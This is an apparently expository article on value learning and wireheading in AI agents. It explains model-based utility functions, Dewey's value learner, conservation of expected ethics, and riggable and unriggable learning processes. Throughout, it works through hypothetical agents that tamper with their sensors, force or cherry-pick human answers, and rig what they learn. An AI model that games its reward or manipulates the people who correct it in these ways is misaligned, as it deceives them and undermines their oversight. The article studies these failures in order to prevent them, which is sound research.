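A utility function of the whole history does not have to fail this way, because the history includes the agent's actions. The designers could give a low utility to every history in which the agent programs the box, but they would have to recognise all such actions in advance. In the real world, these include taping a photograph over a camera and paying someone else to do it. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A Utility-Maximizing Varient of AIXI*, raised the underlying objection that such functions depend only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside it.

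### Utility functions defined on a model

Hibbard's answer was to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world. He began with his own motives. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the dogs, and because he wanted to look after them, he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model wrong.

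His agent works in two steps. It looks for the model *q* that best explains its history, which is the one with the highest value of *P*(*h* | *q*) multiplied by the model's prior probability. It then considers the sequences of hidden states *z* that the modelled world might have gone through, and averages their utilities:

*U*(*h*) = Σ{*z*} *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

The function *u* can refer to things in the modelled world, such as whether the customer has the sandwich. Suppose the drone tapes a photograph of a happy customer over its camera and can no longer see where it is going. This would raise the value of a function that counts happy customers on camera, but not the value of Hibbard's function. The history also records the taping, so in the model the new image comes from the photograph, and the customer is no more likely to have a sandwich.

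Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it can guess right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it sees only what it has put there, and its average falls to 0.5. In the other example, the agent must match a variable it never observes by inferring its value from two that it does observe. These variables follow a regular cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of disruption at each step, so old observations gradually become less useful.

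Both worlds contain some randomness, and the argument depends on it. In a completely predictable world, the agent could learn the cycle once and would have no further reason to look. It would also gain nothing from deceiving itself, so it would be indifferent to the box.

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples prove nothing about agents in general. Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave a short proof for one class of utility functions in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They divide each state of the modelled world into the delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors, and the inner state, which is everything else. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion does not affect expected utility, so the agent has no incentive to create one. If the delusion can change utility by at most a small amount, it can change the value of an action by no more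 than that amount.

Everitt and Hutter also found a utility function that leaves the agent with an incentive to tamper with its reward. It gives each state a utility equal to the reward as it appears after the delusion has altered it, so utility is highest when the agent has fixed its own reward at the maximum. This function refers to the agent's model, as Hibbard recommended, but a utility function also has to refer to the right part of the model. They thought it would generally be hard to tell which part of an opaque model describes the sensors.

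A model-based utility function is still a function of the history, because the model itself depends on everything the agent has done and observed. Hibbard makes this point in a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His agent therefore fits Dewey's definition of an observation-utility maximiser, and so does Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker. The delusion box is an objection to utility functions that depend only on observations, and Dewey's definition allows better ones.

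The same conversion appears in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, where Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates money to save a life in Africa and will probably never see the result. An agent can replace the value of an unseen result with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, without changing the agent's expected utility. However, this changes the agent's regret, which measures how far it falls short of a better-informed agent, so learning guarantees that rely on regret may not carry over.

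### Finding the valued things in the model

The harder problem is to connect *u* to the model. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learnt anything, so they cannot refer to a particular variable in the model. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification instead, which might consist of text, images or recordings. The agent spends a training period learning its model, looks for something in it that matches the specification, and only then begins to pursue its real goal. In one of his examples, the function returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find John Smith, and then his health, in its model.

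How feasible this is depends on how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model and the utility function together, but if they know nothing about it, a model-based function is impossible. Hibbard puts the physical world between these extremes and expects designers to know enough about it to write specifications that work. He assumes someone will supply the matching algorithm.

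Hibbard's own example suggests that this assumes a lot. The agent had to match "the environment variable that is not observed", which worked because there was exactly one. If there had been two, the agent could not have determined which one was meant, and if there had been none, it would have failed or kept searching. Although that world had only three variables, each either true or false, Hibbard ran a computer search through 1,458 candidate models to check that no equally short alternative fitted the same observations. He also accepted that coincidences during training could lead the agent to a different model.

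*Math for AI safety* (2026) addresses the related problem of working out an agent's model from its behaviour. Because the agent learns this model in training, engineers can build the system without knowing what the model contains. Researchers could change or hide parts of the environment and record how the agent's choices respond. If the agent always chooses perfectly, these tests reveal the exact causal structure of everything that influences its utility. But the researchers must already know the utility function and be able to identify the variables they want to change. The method could therefore help to check a model of familiar things, but it would help much less in finding John Smith's health among variables that nobody has identified, especially if his health made no difference to what the agent was pursuing in training.

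### AIXI without reward

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to a very wide class of utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They were partly concerned that AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, and thought a goal that users could specify separately might be safer.

A program that stops producing output adds nothing more to a total of rewards, but once a general utility function replaces the rewards, the designers have to decide what an unfinished history is worth. They could treat the end of the output as the agent's death and give the short history its own utility. Wyeth and Hutter propose another reading, in which the program just doesn't specify what comes next. The agent then considers every way the history might continue and assumes the worst, using a form of averaging called a Choquet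 integral.

Whether an ending means death or ignorance can change what the agent should do. In one of their examples, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, which adds up to 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If an ending means ignorance, the agent also counts the worst possible continuation. The only rewards in this world are 1 and 2, so that continuation brings 1 at every step and adds another 2/3. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should take it. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation is no better than death.

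Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. They describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* for first taking a certain action at step *t*. Waiting one more step always improves the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They also found that their reading of unfinished histories makes the value of a policy somewhat easier to approximate by computer than the death reading does.

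The extension makes Dewey's substitution mathematically rigorous and requires designers to choose how the agent values its own ending. It does not protect the agent from delusion. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker has a continuous utility function, since each step of delay halves the value of success, so it belongs to the class that Wyeth and Hutter allow. Wyeth and Hutter describe the best policy for a given utility function but do not address how to choose that function.

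### Writing the whole function in advance

That choice is difficult even if the agent never tampers with its sensors and can identify in its model everything the designers had in mind. The function has to assign a sensible number to every possible history, including those the designers never thought of. An agent that cares only about John Smith's health might stop him from riding his bicycle, and eventually confine him to a locked ward. Adding his happiness and wealth to the function would help, but the designers would then have to decide how to weigh health against money, for him and for everyone else the agent affects.

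Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a superintelligent machine will do what its makers programmed it to do, which may not be what they intended. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers one reason to expect this mismatch. People's values depend on one another, so an observer can often infer one value from others, and a simple utility function hides that structure. A list of approved outcomes might record that John Smith values his bicycle but not why, so it would be little use if he moved to a city where cycling is dangerous.

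A mistake in the list would also be hard to correct once the agent was running. According to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Dewey and others responded by suggesting that designers instead leave the agent's values unfinished at the start and let it learn them as it develops, much as children do.

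## How a value learner works

A value learner starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and it updates the probabilities as it gains experience. Dewey defined it by replacing the single function *U* in a utility maximiser's formula with an average over the candidates:

*a*ₜ = argmax{*a*ₜ} Σ{*h*ₘ} *P*₁(*h*ₘ | *h*ₜ₋₁*a*ₜ) × Σ{*U*} *P*₂(*U* | *h*ₘ) × *U*(*h*ₘ)

*P*₁ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the agent's actions and observations, given its history so far and the action it is considering. These histories include the agent's later actions, so the agent has to predict its own choices as well as what the world will do. *P*₂ is a probability distribution over utility functions, given a complete history. It is the agent's evidence model, and it determines what the agent would conclude about its goal from everything it had done and observed.

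To evaluate an action, the agent uses every candidate function to score each history that might follow, and weights each score by the probability the function would have after that history. It then averages the results using *P*₁ and takes the action with the highest average.

The inner sum is itself a function of the history:

*V*(*h*) = Σ{*U*} *P*₂(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

*V* stays the same however much the agent learns, because it already covers what the agent would learn in each history. A value learner is therefore a kind of observation-utility maximiser. *Value learners & wireheading* likewise notes that a rule for changing utility functions based on the history just produces another utility function of the history. The advantage is that designers can specify *V* without scoring every history themselves, though they must still supply the candidate utility functions and decide what counts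 as evidence for each one.

### A word as a goal and a word as a clue

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compared the two kinds of agent in her notes for *Superintelligence 21*. In her example, an AI's owner keeps calling various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, and would then be willing to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden, which is what it cares about. Tricking the owner would not help, because it would make the word a worse clue. A value learner might also do things it does not expect the owner to call friendly, if the values it has learnt support them. This is useful if the owner has overlooked something, but dangerous if the AI has learnt the wrong values.

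In the discussion below the notes, one reader objected that the distinction would not survive training, because the owner's comments fit two hypotheses equally well: that the AI should do friendly things, and that it should do whatever makes the owner say "friendly", including torture. Another reader replied that saying the word makes an action a training example, but not an instance of what the AI is meant to identify.

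The objection holds for a program that only learns to predict the owner's comments, because such a program counts a comment as a success however it came about. Grace's value learner needs an evidence model that already treats comments as effects of something else. Its designers have to build in this assumption because the comments alone cannot show whether it is true, just as the agent's observations could not settle the question in Cohen and his colleagues' magic box example.

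### What it is worth to ask

The sandwich drone shows how the formula leads an agent to ask about its goal. Suppose the drone gives "deliver to work" a probability of 0.6 and "deliver to home" a probability of 0.4. A sandwich delivered to the right place is worth 1, and one delivered to the wrong place is worth 0. The drone can ask the customer, which subtracts 0.1 from the value, and the answer is correct 95 per cent of the time.

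If the drone does not ask, it should fly to work, and it expects 0.6. If it asks and goes where the customer tells it, there are four possible outcomes:

| Right destination | Answer | Probability | Value of the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | "Work" | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 1 |
| Work | "Home" | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0 |
| Home | "Home" | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 1 |
| Home | "Work" | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0 |

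The delivery is worth 0.57 + 0.38 = 0.95 on average, and subtracting the cost of asking leaves 0.85, so the drone should ask. It should also follow whichever answer it gets, since "work" raises the probability of work to 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97, and "home" raises the probability of home to 0.38/0.41, or about 0.93. Asking would be worthwhile at any cost below 0.35 or, at a cost of 0.1, as long as the answer was correct more than 70 per cent of the time.

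This result depends on the drone judging each delivery by what it will believe after hearing the answer. Suppose it used its present probabilities instead. It expects to hear "work" with probability 0.59 and fly to work, which it now values at 0.6. It expects to hear "home" with probability 0.41 and fly home, which it now values at 0.4. Asking would then seem to be worth 0.59 × 0.6 + 0.41 × 0.4 − 0.1, or about 0.42. That is less than the 0.6 it expects from flying to work without asking, so the drone would never ask, even though asking would lead to more correct deliveries.

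Armstrong found that a common way of writing the formula makes this mistake. It bases the probability of each utility function on the agent's present evidence and the action it is considering, and leaves out what the agent will learn later. An agent built this way tends to resist learning, for the same reason that an ordinary utility maximiser protects its goal. In Armstrong's own formula, the probability of each utility function depends on which world the agent is in. He criticised Dewey's version for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent.

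### Why a forced answer is worth nothing

Now suppose the drone can send a signal that makes the customer's phone reply "work", wherever the customer is. A sound evidence model takes the signal into account, so it gives this reply a probability of 1 if work is the right destination and also 1 if home is. The updated probability of work is

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

The forced reply doesn't change the drone's beliefs, so its best delivery is still worth 0.6, and the drone has wasted any resources it used to send the signal. A reward maximiser that got a reward for each reply of "work" would send the signal as often as it could.

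The evidence model can treat the two replies differently because the history includes the drone's own actions. If a faulty model assigned a forced reply the usual 95 per cent reliability, forcing the answer would seem to be worth 0.97 before costs, slightly more than the 0.95 from asking honestly.

A more general rule applies to any agent that updates its beliefs correctly. Let *W* be a hypothesis, and suppose the agent is about to find out whether *o* is true. Its expected probability for *W* afterwards is

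*P*(*W* | *o*) × *P*(*o*) + *P*(*W* | not *o*) × *P*(not *o*)
= *P*(*W* and *o*) + *P*(*W* and not *o*)
= *P*(*W*)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds the probabilities of the only two ways *W* can be true. When the drone asks its question, the probability of work has a 0.59 chance of rising to 0.97 and a 0.41 chance of falling to 0.07. The average is still 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.6, so the drone cannot expect asking to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

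Armstrong takes this rule's name, "conservation of expected evidence", from a post on the forum LessWrong. The rule is closely related to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which an agent that knows its future probabilities should have them now.

The rule follows from the laws of probability for ordinary facts, but designers have to make sure it holds for values, because the evidence model they write may not fit the agent's predictions about the world. Armstrong calls this version "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever action the agent takes, the expected later probability that a given utility function is correct must equal its present probability. Designers can achieve this by treating the correct utility function as a fixed fact that the agent cannot change, and deriving both *P*₁ and *P*₂ from a single set of beliefs about that fact and the evidence for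 it.

Armstrong also showed that the averages alone are not enough. Suppose the drone does not know which destination is easier to reach, but expects the message to name the harder one as correct. Work and home can remain equally probable on average, but the drone still has a reason to avoid the message, which would commit it to the harder delivery. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as which destination is easier.

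*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a simple test for a design: whether pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains would have positive expected utility for the AI. The paper considers an AI that flags pictures of the handwritten digit 9 and updates its utility function from people's corrections. If the AI scores its actions by the utility function it will have later, it may gain by making people give corrections that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the paper suggests having the AI predict the updates with a model in which its actions cannot influence them. The model would be false, but an AI that used it would have no reason to press the button.

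### Using reward as evidence

A value learner can also learn from an ordinary reward signal. Everitt and Hutter call this value reinforcement learning in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s*. A person looks at that state and gives a reward equal to its utility under their own utility function, which the agent does not know. The agent sees only the reward *r* that reaches it, which may differ from the reward the person gave if the agent has tampered with its sensor.

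The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* predicts the state that each action will lead to and the reward the agent will see there. *C* gives a probability to each utility function. When the agent sees reward *r* in state *s*, it rules out every function that does not assign *r* to *s*, and rescales the probabilities of the others. The value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ{*s*,*r*} *B*(*s* | *a*) × *B*(*r* | *s*) × Σ{*u*} *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) × *u*(*s*)

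This formula has the same structure as Dewey's, but an agent that simply maximises it behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. Every function that remains after the update assigns *r* to *s*, so the inner sum equals *r* whatever the probabilities are. The formula then reduces to the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and probability 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to always show 1, it will see a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only the less likely function allows this, so the agent will become certain that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it tampers with the evidence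 to make it point to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

The fault lies in *C*, which treats the reward the agent sees as if it had come straight from the person. This is the mistake that the drone would make if it trusted a forced reply. An accurate model of how tampering alters the reward would probably solve the problem directly, according to Everitt and Hutter, but they fear that such a model would be too hard to specify in most cases. They restrict the agent's actions instead. It may take an action only if, in every state that could result,

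*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every possible reward. In other words, the rewards the agent expects to see must be as likely as its beliefs about the utility function imply. Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency-preserving.

In the lost position, *C* assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. These probabilities differ from those of *C*, so the agent may not take that action. If it leaves the sensor alone, the probabilities match, and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

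Everitt and Hutter proved that the value of any permitted action reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ{*s*,*u*} *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*)

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. The proof uses a version of Armstrong's rule, under which a permitted action leaves the expected probability of each utility function unchanged. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in the fridge, where deciding to look should not make you believe there is milk, but seeing it should.

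They also tested the idea in a small simulation, where each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed the highest reward. In most versions of the simulation, the restriction left the value learner with only states in which the sensor showed the true reward. The method's main practical advantage is that designers do not have to list the actions that count as tampering.

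The method needs *B* and *C* to agree whenever the sensor is honest. In the simulation, the agent worked out *C* from two states that the researchers knew to be honest, but nobody has shown how to do this for a large and realistic set of utility functions. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The candidates might also include the function mentioned earlier that equates utility with the reward the sensor shows, and no observation could rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be small enough for this not to matter.

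They expect the same approach to work for agents that learn from what people do or recommend. Those agents can also gain by tampering with the evidence, since any signal from which an agent learns its goal could be altered to indicate an easier one.

### Whether every value learner is a reward maximiser

In April 2011, Curt Welch raised a more basic objection in a Usenet discussion of an earlier draft of Dewey's paper. He argued that any value learner, once built, would have to be a reward maximiser. It would need hardware to calculate expected value, so it could be seen as two machines, one that calculates a number and another that chooses actions to maximise it. The number would in effect be a reward. The calculator would also be part of the physical world, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that it could modify the calculator.

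The chess agent shows that a system can have beliefs about utility functions and still behave exactly like a reward maximiser. That agent interpreted evidence in a faulty way, but Welch's argument is meant to apply to every value learner, because all of them need hardware.

His argument applies to the hedonistic agent described earlier, which judges a future by the utility function it will have then. Dewey's agent is closer to the realistic agent, because it judges every plan by its present calculator. If the drone rewrote its calculator to show 1,000 and then hovered over a field, no sandwich would arrive. Its present calculator therefore gives that plan a value of 0, compared with 0.85 for asking and delivering.

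Tim Tyler, who had started the discussion, replied instead that designers can build the goal in if the part that evaluates outcomes is inside the agent, but if it is outside, the agent has to work out the goal from its rewards. He imagined an agent that had received a reward of 1 each time it took action D and 3 each time it took action E. A reward maximiser would probably choose E next, while an agent with a utility function could still choose D. Welch answered that the designers could give larger rewards for D, and that with enough training a good learner would match any utility function. That may be true of its behaviour in training, but the two agents could still behave differently if they found a way to get the reward without doing D.

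Welch's objection is stronger against some practical designs. Engineers might build a calculator that outputs a number after each action, then use this number to train a second system to choose the actions. The number would work as a reward, and the second system might learn to seek it. Welch's own proposal has the same weakness. He suggested putting sensors in people's brains and broadcasting their reward signals to robots, which would try to maximise some combined measure. He thought this would make the robots value learners in Dewey's sense, but he recognised that they could block or fake the signals. A value learner would have to treat the signals as evidence about what people want, and give a faked one no weight.

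Tyler also accepted part of the objection. He thought systems like Dewey's were likely to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he did not think all of them would.

### Learning a goal and revising one

Dewey's formula is easiest to apply when the right utility function is a fixed fact that the agent does not yet know. The customer is already at work or at home, and the drone only has to find out which. People's values are often less settled, and a person may have to think before there is a definite answer about what they value.

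London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, studied agents that are still working out their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. Both want it, and at first they think that dividing it would only move a fixed amount of value from one to the other. After some thought, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that is better for both. London and Mohseni call this refinement, because each person distinguishes different ways of carrying out an option they had considered as a whole.

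Their model includes a rule much like conservation of expected evidence. The value an agent now gives an option must equal the value it expects to give that option after refinement, so it cannot expect reflection to shift its values in a particular direction. Reflection can still be useful. Suppose a customer values lunch at the office at 6. He could eat at his desk or in the canteen, and he expects one would be worth 8 to him and the other 4, but he has not thought about which. Choosing at random would give him 6 on average, but if he thinks first, he can choose the one worth 8.

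London and Mohseni proved that refining one of the best available options has a positive expected value if reflection itself takes away no value and the agent is uncertain about how the option will divide. When each round of reflection takes away a fixed amount of value and brings a smaller benefit than the last, the agent should continue until the expected benefit of another round is less than that amount. They conclude that agents should treat their utility functions as "provisional hypotheses".

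This may be no different from learning facts, since the customer could be said to discover a fact about himself. London and Mohseni argue that it is different, partly because extra information about the world can harm players in a game, whereas refinement can turn a conflict into a game from which both players expect to gain. But their result about refinement assumes that the benefits and losses each player discovers are independent of the other's. It does not hold if the players are sure that one side's gain will always be the other's loss, as in chess.

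The difference matters more when designers choose the candidate utility functions. If the drone's candidates cover only work and home, it cannot learn from any answer that the customer prefers the canteen to his desk. London and Mohseni allow an agent to include a catch-all option for actions it has not yet considered, and to divide it up later. The mathematics can then represent new possibilities, but the agent still has to think of them.

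The two kinds of learning also have different standards of success. A drone that learns its customer's wishes is wrong if it delivers to the wrong place, however much it has thought. An agent that refines its own values is judged by its own later values, so it could follow the theorem fully and still reach a goal its customer rejects. The theorem is therefore a better argument for giving people time to reflect than for letting a machine revise its own goal.

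People's wishes can also change while a value learner is working for them, and its designers have to decide which wishes count. If the right destination is wherever the customer was when he placed the order, the drone gains nothing by getting him to move. If it is wherever he is when the sandwich arrives, the drone could try to persuade him to go to the office. Suppose this was certain to work and carried a penalty of less than 0.15. Persuading him would then be worth more than the 0.85 the drone expects from asking, even if its evidence model was perfectly accurate, because persuasion would change which destination was right.

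## How value learning can go wrong

A mistake in a value learner's evidence model or in its set of candidate utility functions can leave it pursuing the wrong goal with great confidence. Supporters of value learning hope that uncertainty will limit the damage, because an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people correct it. How strong that reason is depends on what other ways the agent has to learn the right goal.

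### Evidence that the agent produces itself

If the sandwich drone's evidence model treats a forced reply as equally reliable as an honest one, the drone will prefer to make the customer's phone reply "work" instead of asking him. The forced reply raises the drone's confidence in that destination from 0.6 to about 0.97, and it flies to his workplace. The customer wants the sandwich there only 60 per cent of the time, so if forcing the reply carries a penalty of 0.1, the plan's true value is 0.5, less than the 0.6 the drone would get by flying there without contacting him.

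Armstrong calls this kind of behaviour motivated value selection. The agent can affect what it will come to value, so its present values influence which new ones it acquires. A capable agent could do this without forging anything, by asking the person most likely to give a convenient answer, waiting until that person was tired, or choosing an ambiguous word. One of Armstrong's examples is the trolley problem. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it. An agent that generalises from people's verdicts could ask about whichever version gives the verdict it needs. All the answers would be sincere, so an evidence model that only looked for forged messages would accept them.

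An agent can also manipulate its values by not asking people what it should value. In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It knows that people would answer "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will value only cakes and make one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its divided values, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to ask.

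Conservation of expected ethics rules this out, since an agent that knows what it will come to value must already value it. But Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys the rule in general, so he also proposed a cruder remedy called indifference. When the agent changes from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, its designers add a correction:

new utility = *v* − *E*(*v*) + *E*(*u*)

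*E*(*v*) is the utility the agent expects under *v* if the change goes through, and *E*(*u*) is the utility it would expect under *u* if the change fails. Suppose these are 3 and 10. After the change, the agent expects 3 − 3 + 10 = 10, the same as it would without the change, so it has no reason to resist or encourage the change.

An agent that is indifferent to changes in its values has no reason to look after the equipment people use to correct it, and might take that equipment apart for materials. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

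### When an agent can rig what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can manipulate a learning process. They use "reward function" for a rule that scores complete histories, which is what earlier sections called a utility function. A learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability after each complete history *h*. The process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

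Σ{*h*} *P*(*h* | *π*) × Σ{*R*} *P*(*R* | *h*) × *R*

is the same for every policy *π* it could follow. Otherwise it is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the environment *μ* fixes how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ{*μ*} *P*(*R* | *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*)

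Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on how the parents would answer:

| How the parents would answer | Goal the child expects after asking the mother | Goal the child expects after asking the father | Kind of process |
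|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even chances | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents answer independently, the child cannot expect to push the answer towards banking. But when they disagree, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so there is no fact for the child to discover.

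In a chess example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it wants the opposing colour to win, though the coin still decides which side it plays. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

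Riggable processes can lead to even stranger choices. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet both reward functions would give a higher reward if the child asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, while every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

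They then trained simple reinforcement learners on a version of the parents' problem, in a grid of four squares by three. The money was one step north of the start and the stethoscope one step south, the father was one step west and the mother two steps east, and every step cost 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career an even chance. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her:

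| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Value by its own estimate | True value | Value for the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even chances | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

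In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only hearing it will change its goal. In the second, it avoids both parents because its goal won't change unless it hears an answer.

The better learner has a counterfactual goal, which depends on what would have happened under a policy the designers chose. The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that about what people would have written. Similarly, the drone would gain nothing by persuading its customer to go to the office if the right destination was the one he would have chosen without the drone.

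This remedy requires the designers to decide a great deal in advance, including how to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can use. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it, so the designers have to choose between being able to repair the process and preventing the agent from rigging it. The choice is hard because the agent acts on its goal while still learning it, which is one reason to separate learning from acting in the design of a seed AI.

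### When none of the candidates is right

An uninfluenceable process can still lead to a bad goal if the designers left out the right one. Suppose the customer wants his sandwich in the park, but the drone considers only work and home. When the drone asks him to choose, he says "work" seven times out of ten because the office is closer to the park. The drone assumes his answers are 95 per cent reliable, so each "work" multiplies the odds in favour of work by 19, and each "home" divides them by 19. After seven "work" answers and three "home" answers, the odds have risen from 1.5:1 to about 195,000:1 (1.5 × 19⁴). More questions will usually make the drone even more certain.

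The answers suggest that something is wrong. If work were the right destination and the answers were 95 per cent reliable, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of getting three or more wrong out of ten. A person would start to doubt the question, but the drone can compare only the hypotheses it has, and work fits the answers far better than home does. Designers would have to add a separate rule to make the drone stop whenever its best hypothesis fits badly.

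Adding more destinations solves the drone's problem, but with human values in general, it may be unclear what the designers should add. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the standard idea of a utility function, which summarises a person's choices, leaves out much of what people mean by their values. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In the "Less Is More" experiment, children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and know that they will get the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so receive two, but it would be odd to conclude that they prefer two.

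Sotala also discusses how values carry over to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land, with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A list of preferences that included "landowners control the air above them" would not have helped settle the matter, because the judgement depended on why people wanted to control their land. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts built from situations that people found rewarding, and that the feelings attached to these concepts encode part of their value. He gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

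These cases are less of a problem for Dewey's mathematics than for anyone who has to use it. A utility function defined over the whole history can give a low score to a future in which the addict gets the drug he wishes he did not want. But somebody has to include that function among the candidates, and the agent has to find evidence for it beyond the addict's choices, which alone would point to a different function.

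### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Suppose the drone's customer answers "work" 95 per cent of the time when asked where he wants his sandwich. He may want it at work and answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, or he may want it at home and answer correctly 5 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict the same answers, so asking him more often will never show which is true.

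In Armstrong and Mindermann's general version, a person has a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations, and turns what the person wants into behaviour, called the policy *π* = *p*(*R*). Even an observer who knows *π* perfectly, and can therefore predict what the person would do in every situation, cannot work out *R*, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

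Some of these explanations are absurd, even though they fit all the evidence. The customer might want nothing and act as he does regardless. He might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does at every moment, or be perfectly irrational and want the opposite of everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do and as AIXI does by giving more weight to short programs, does not rule out the absurd explanations here. Any full description of the customer's planner and wants determines his behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into one of the absurd explanations. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite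 are about equally simple.

A sensible explanation probably needs more information than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human error in detail. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what people really want must include how much of each price comes from the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation needs more information, but they do not prove it. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest.

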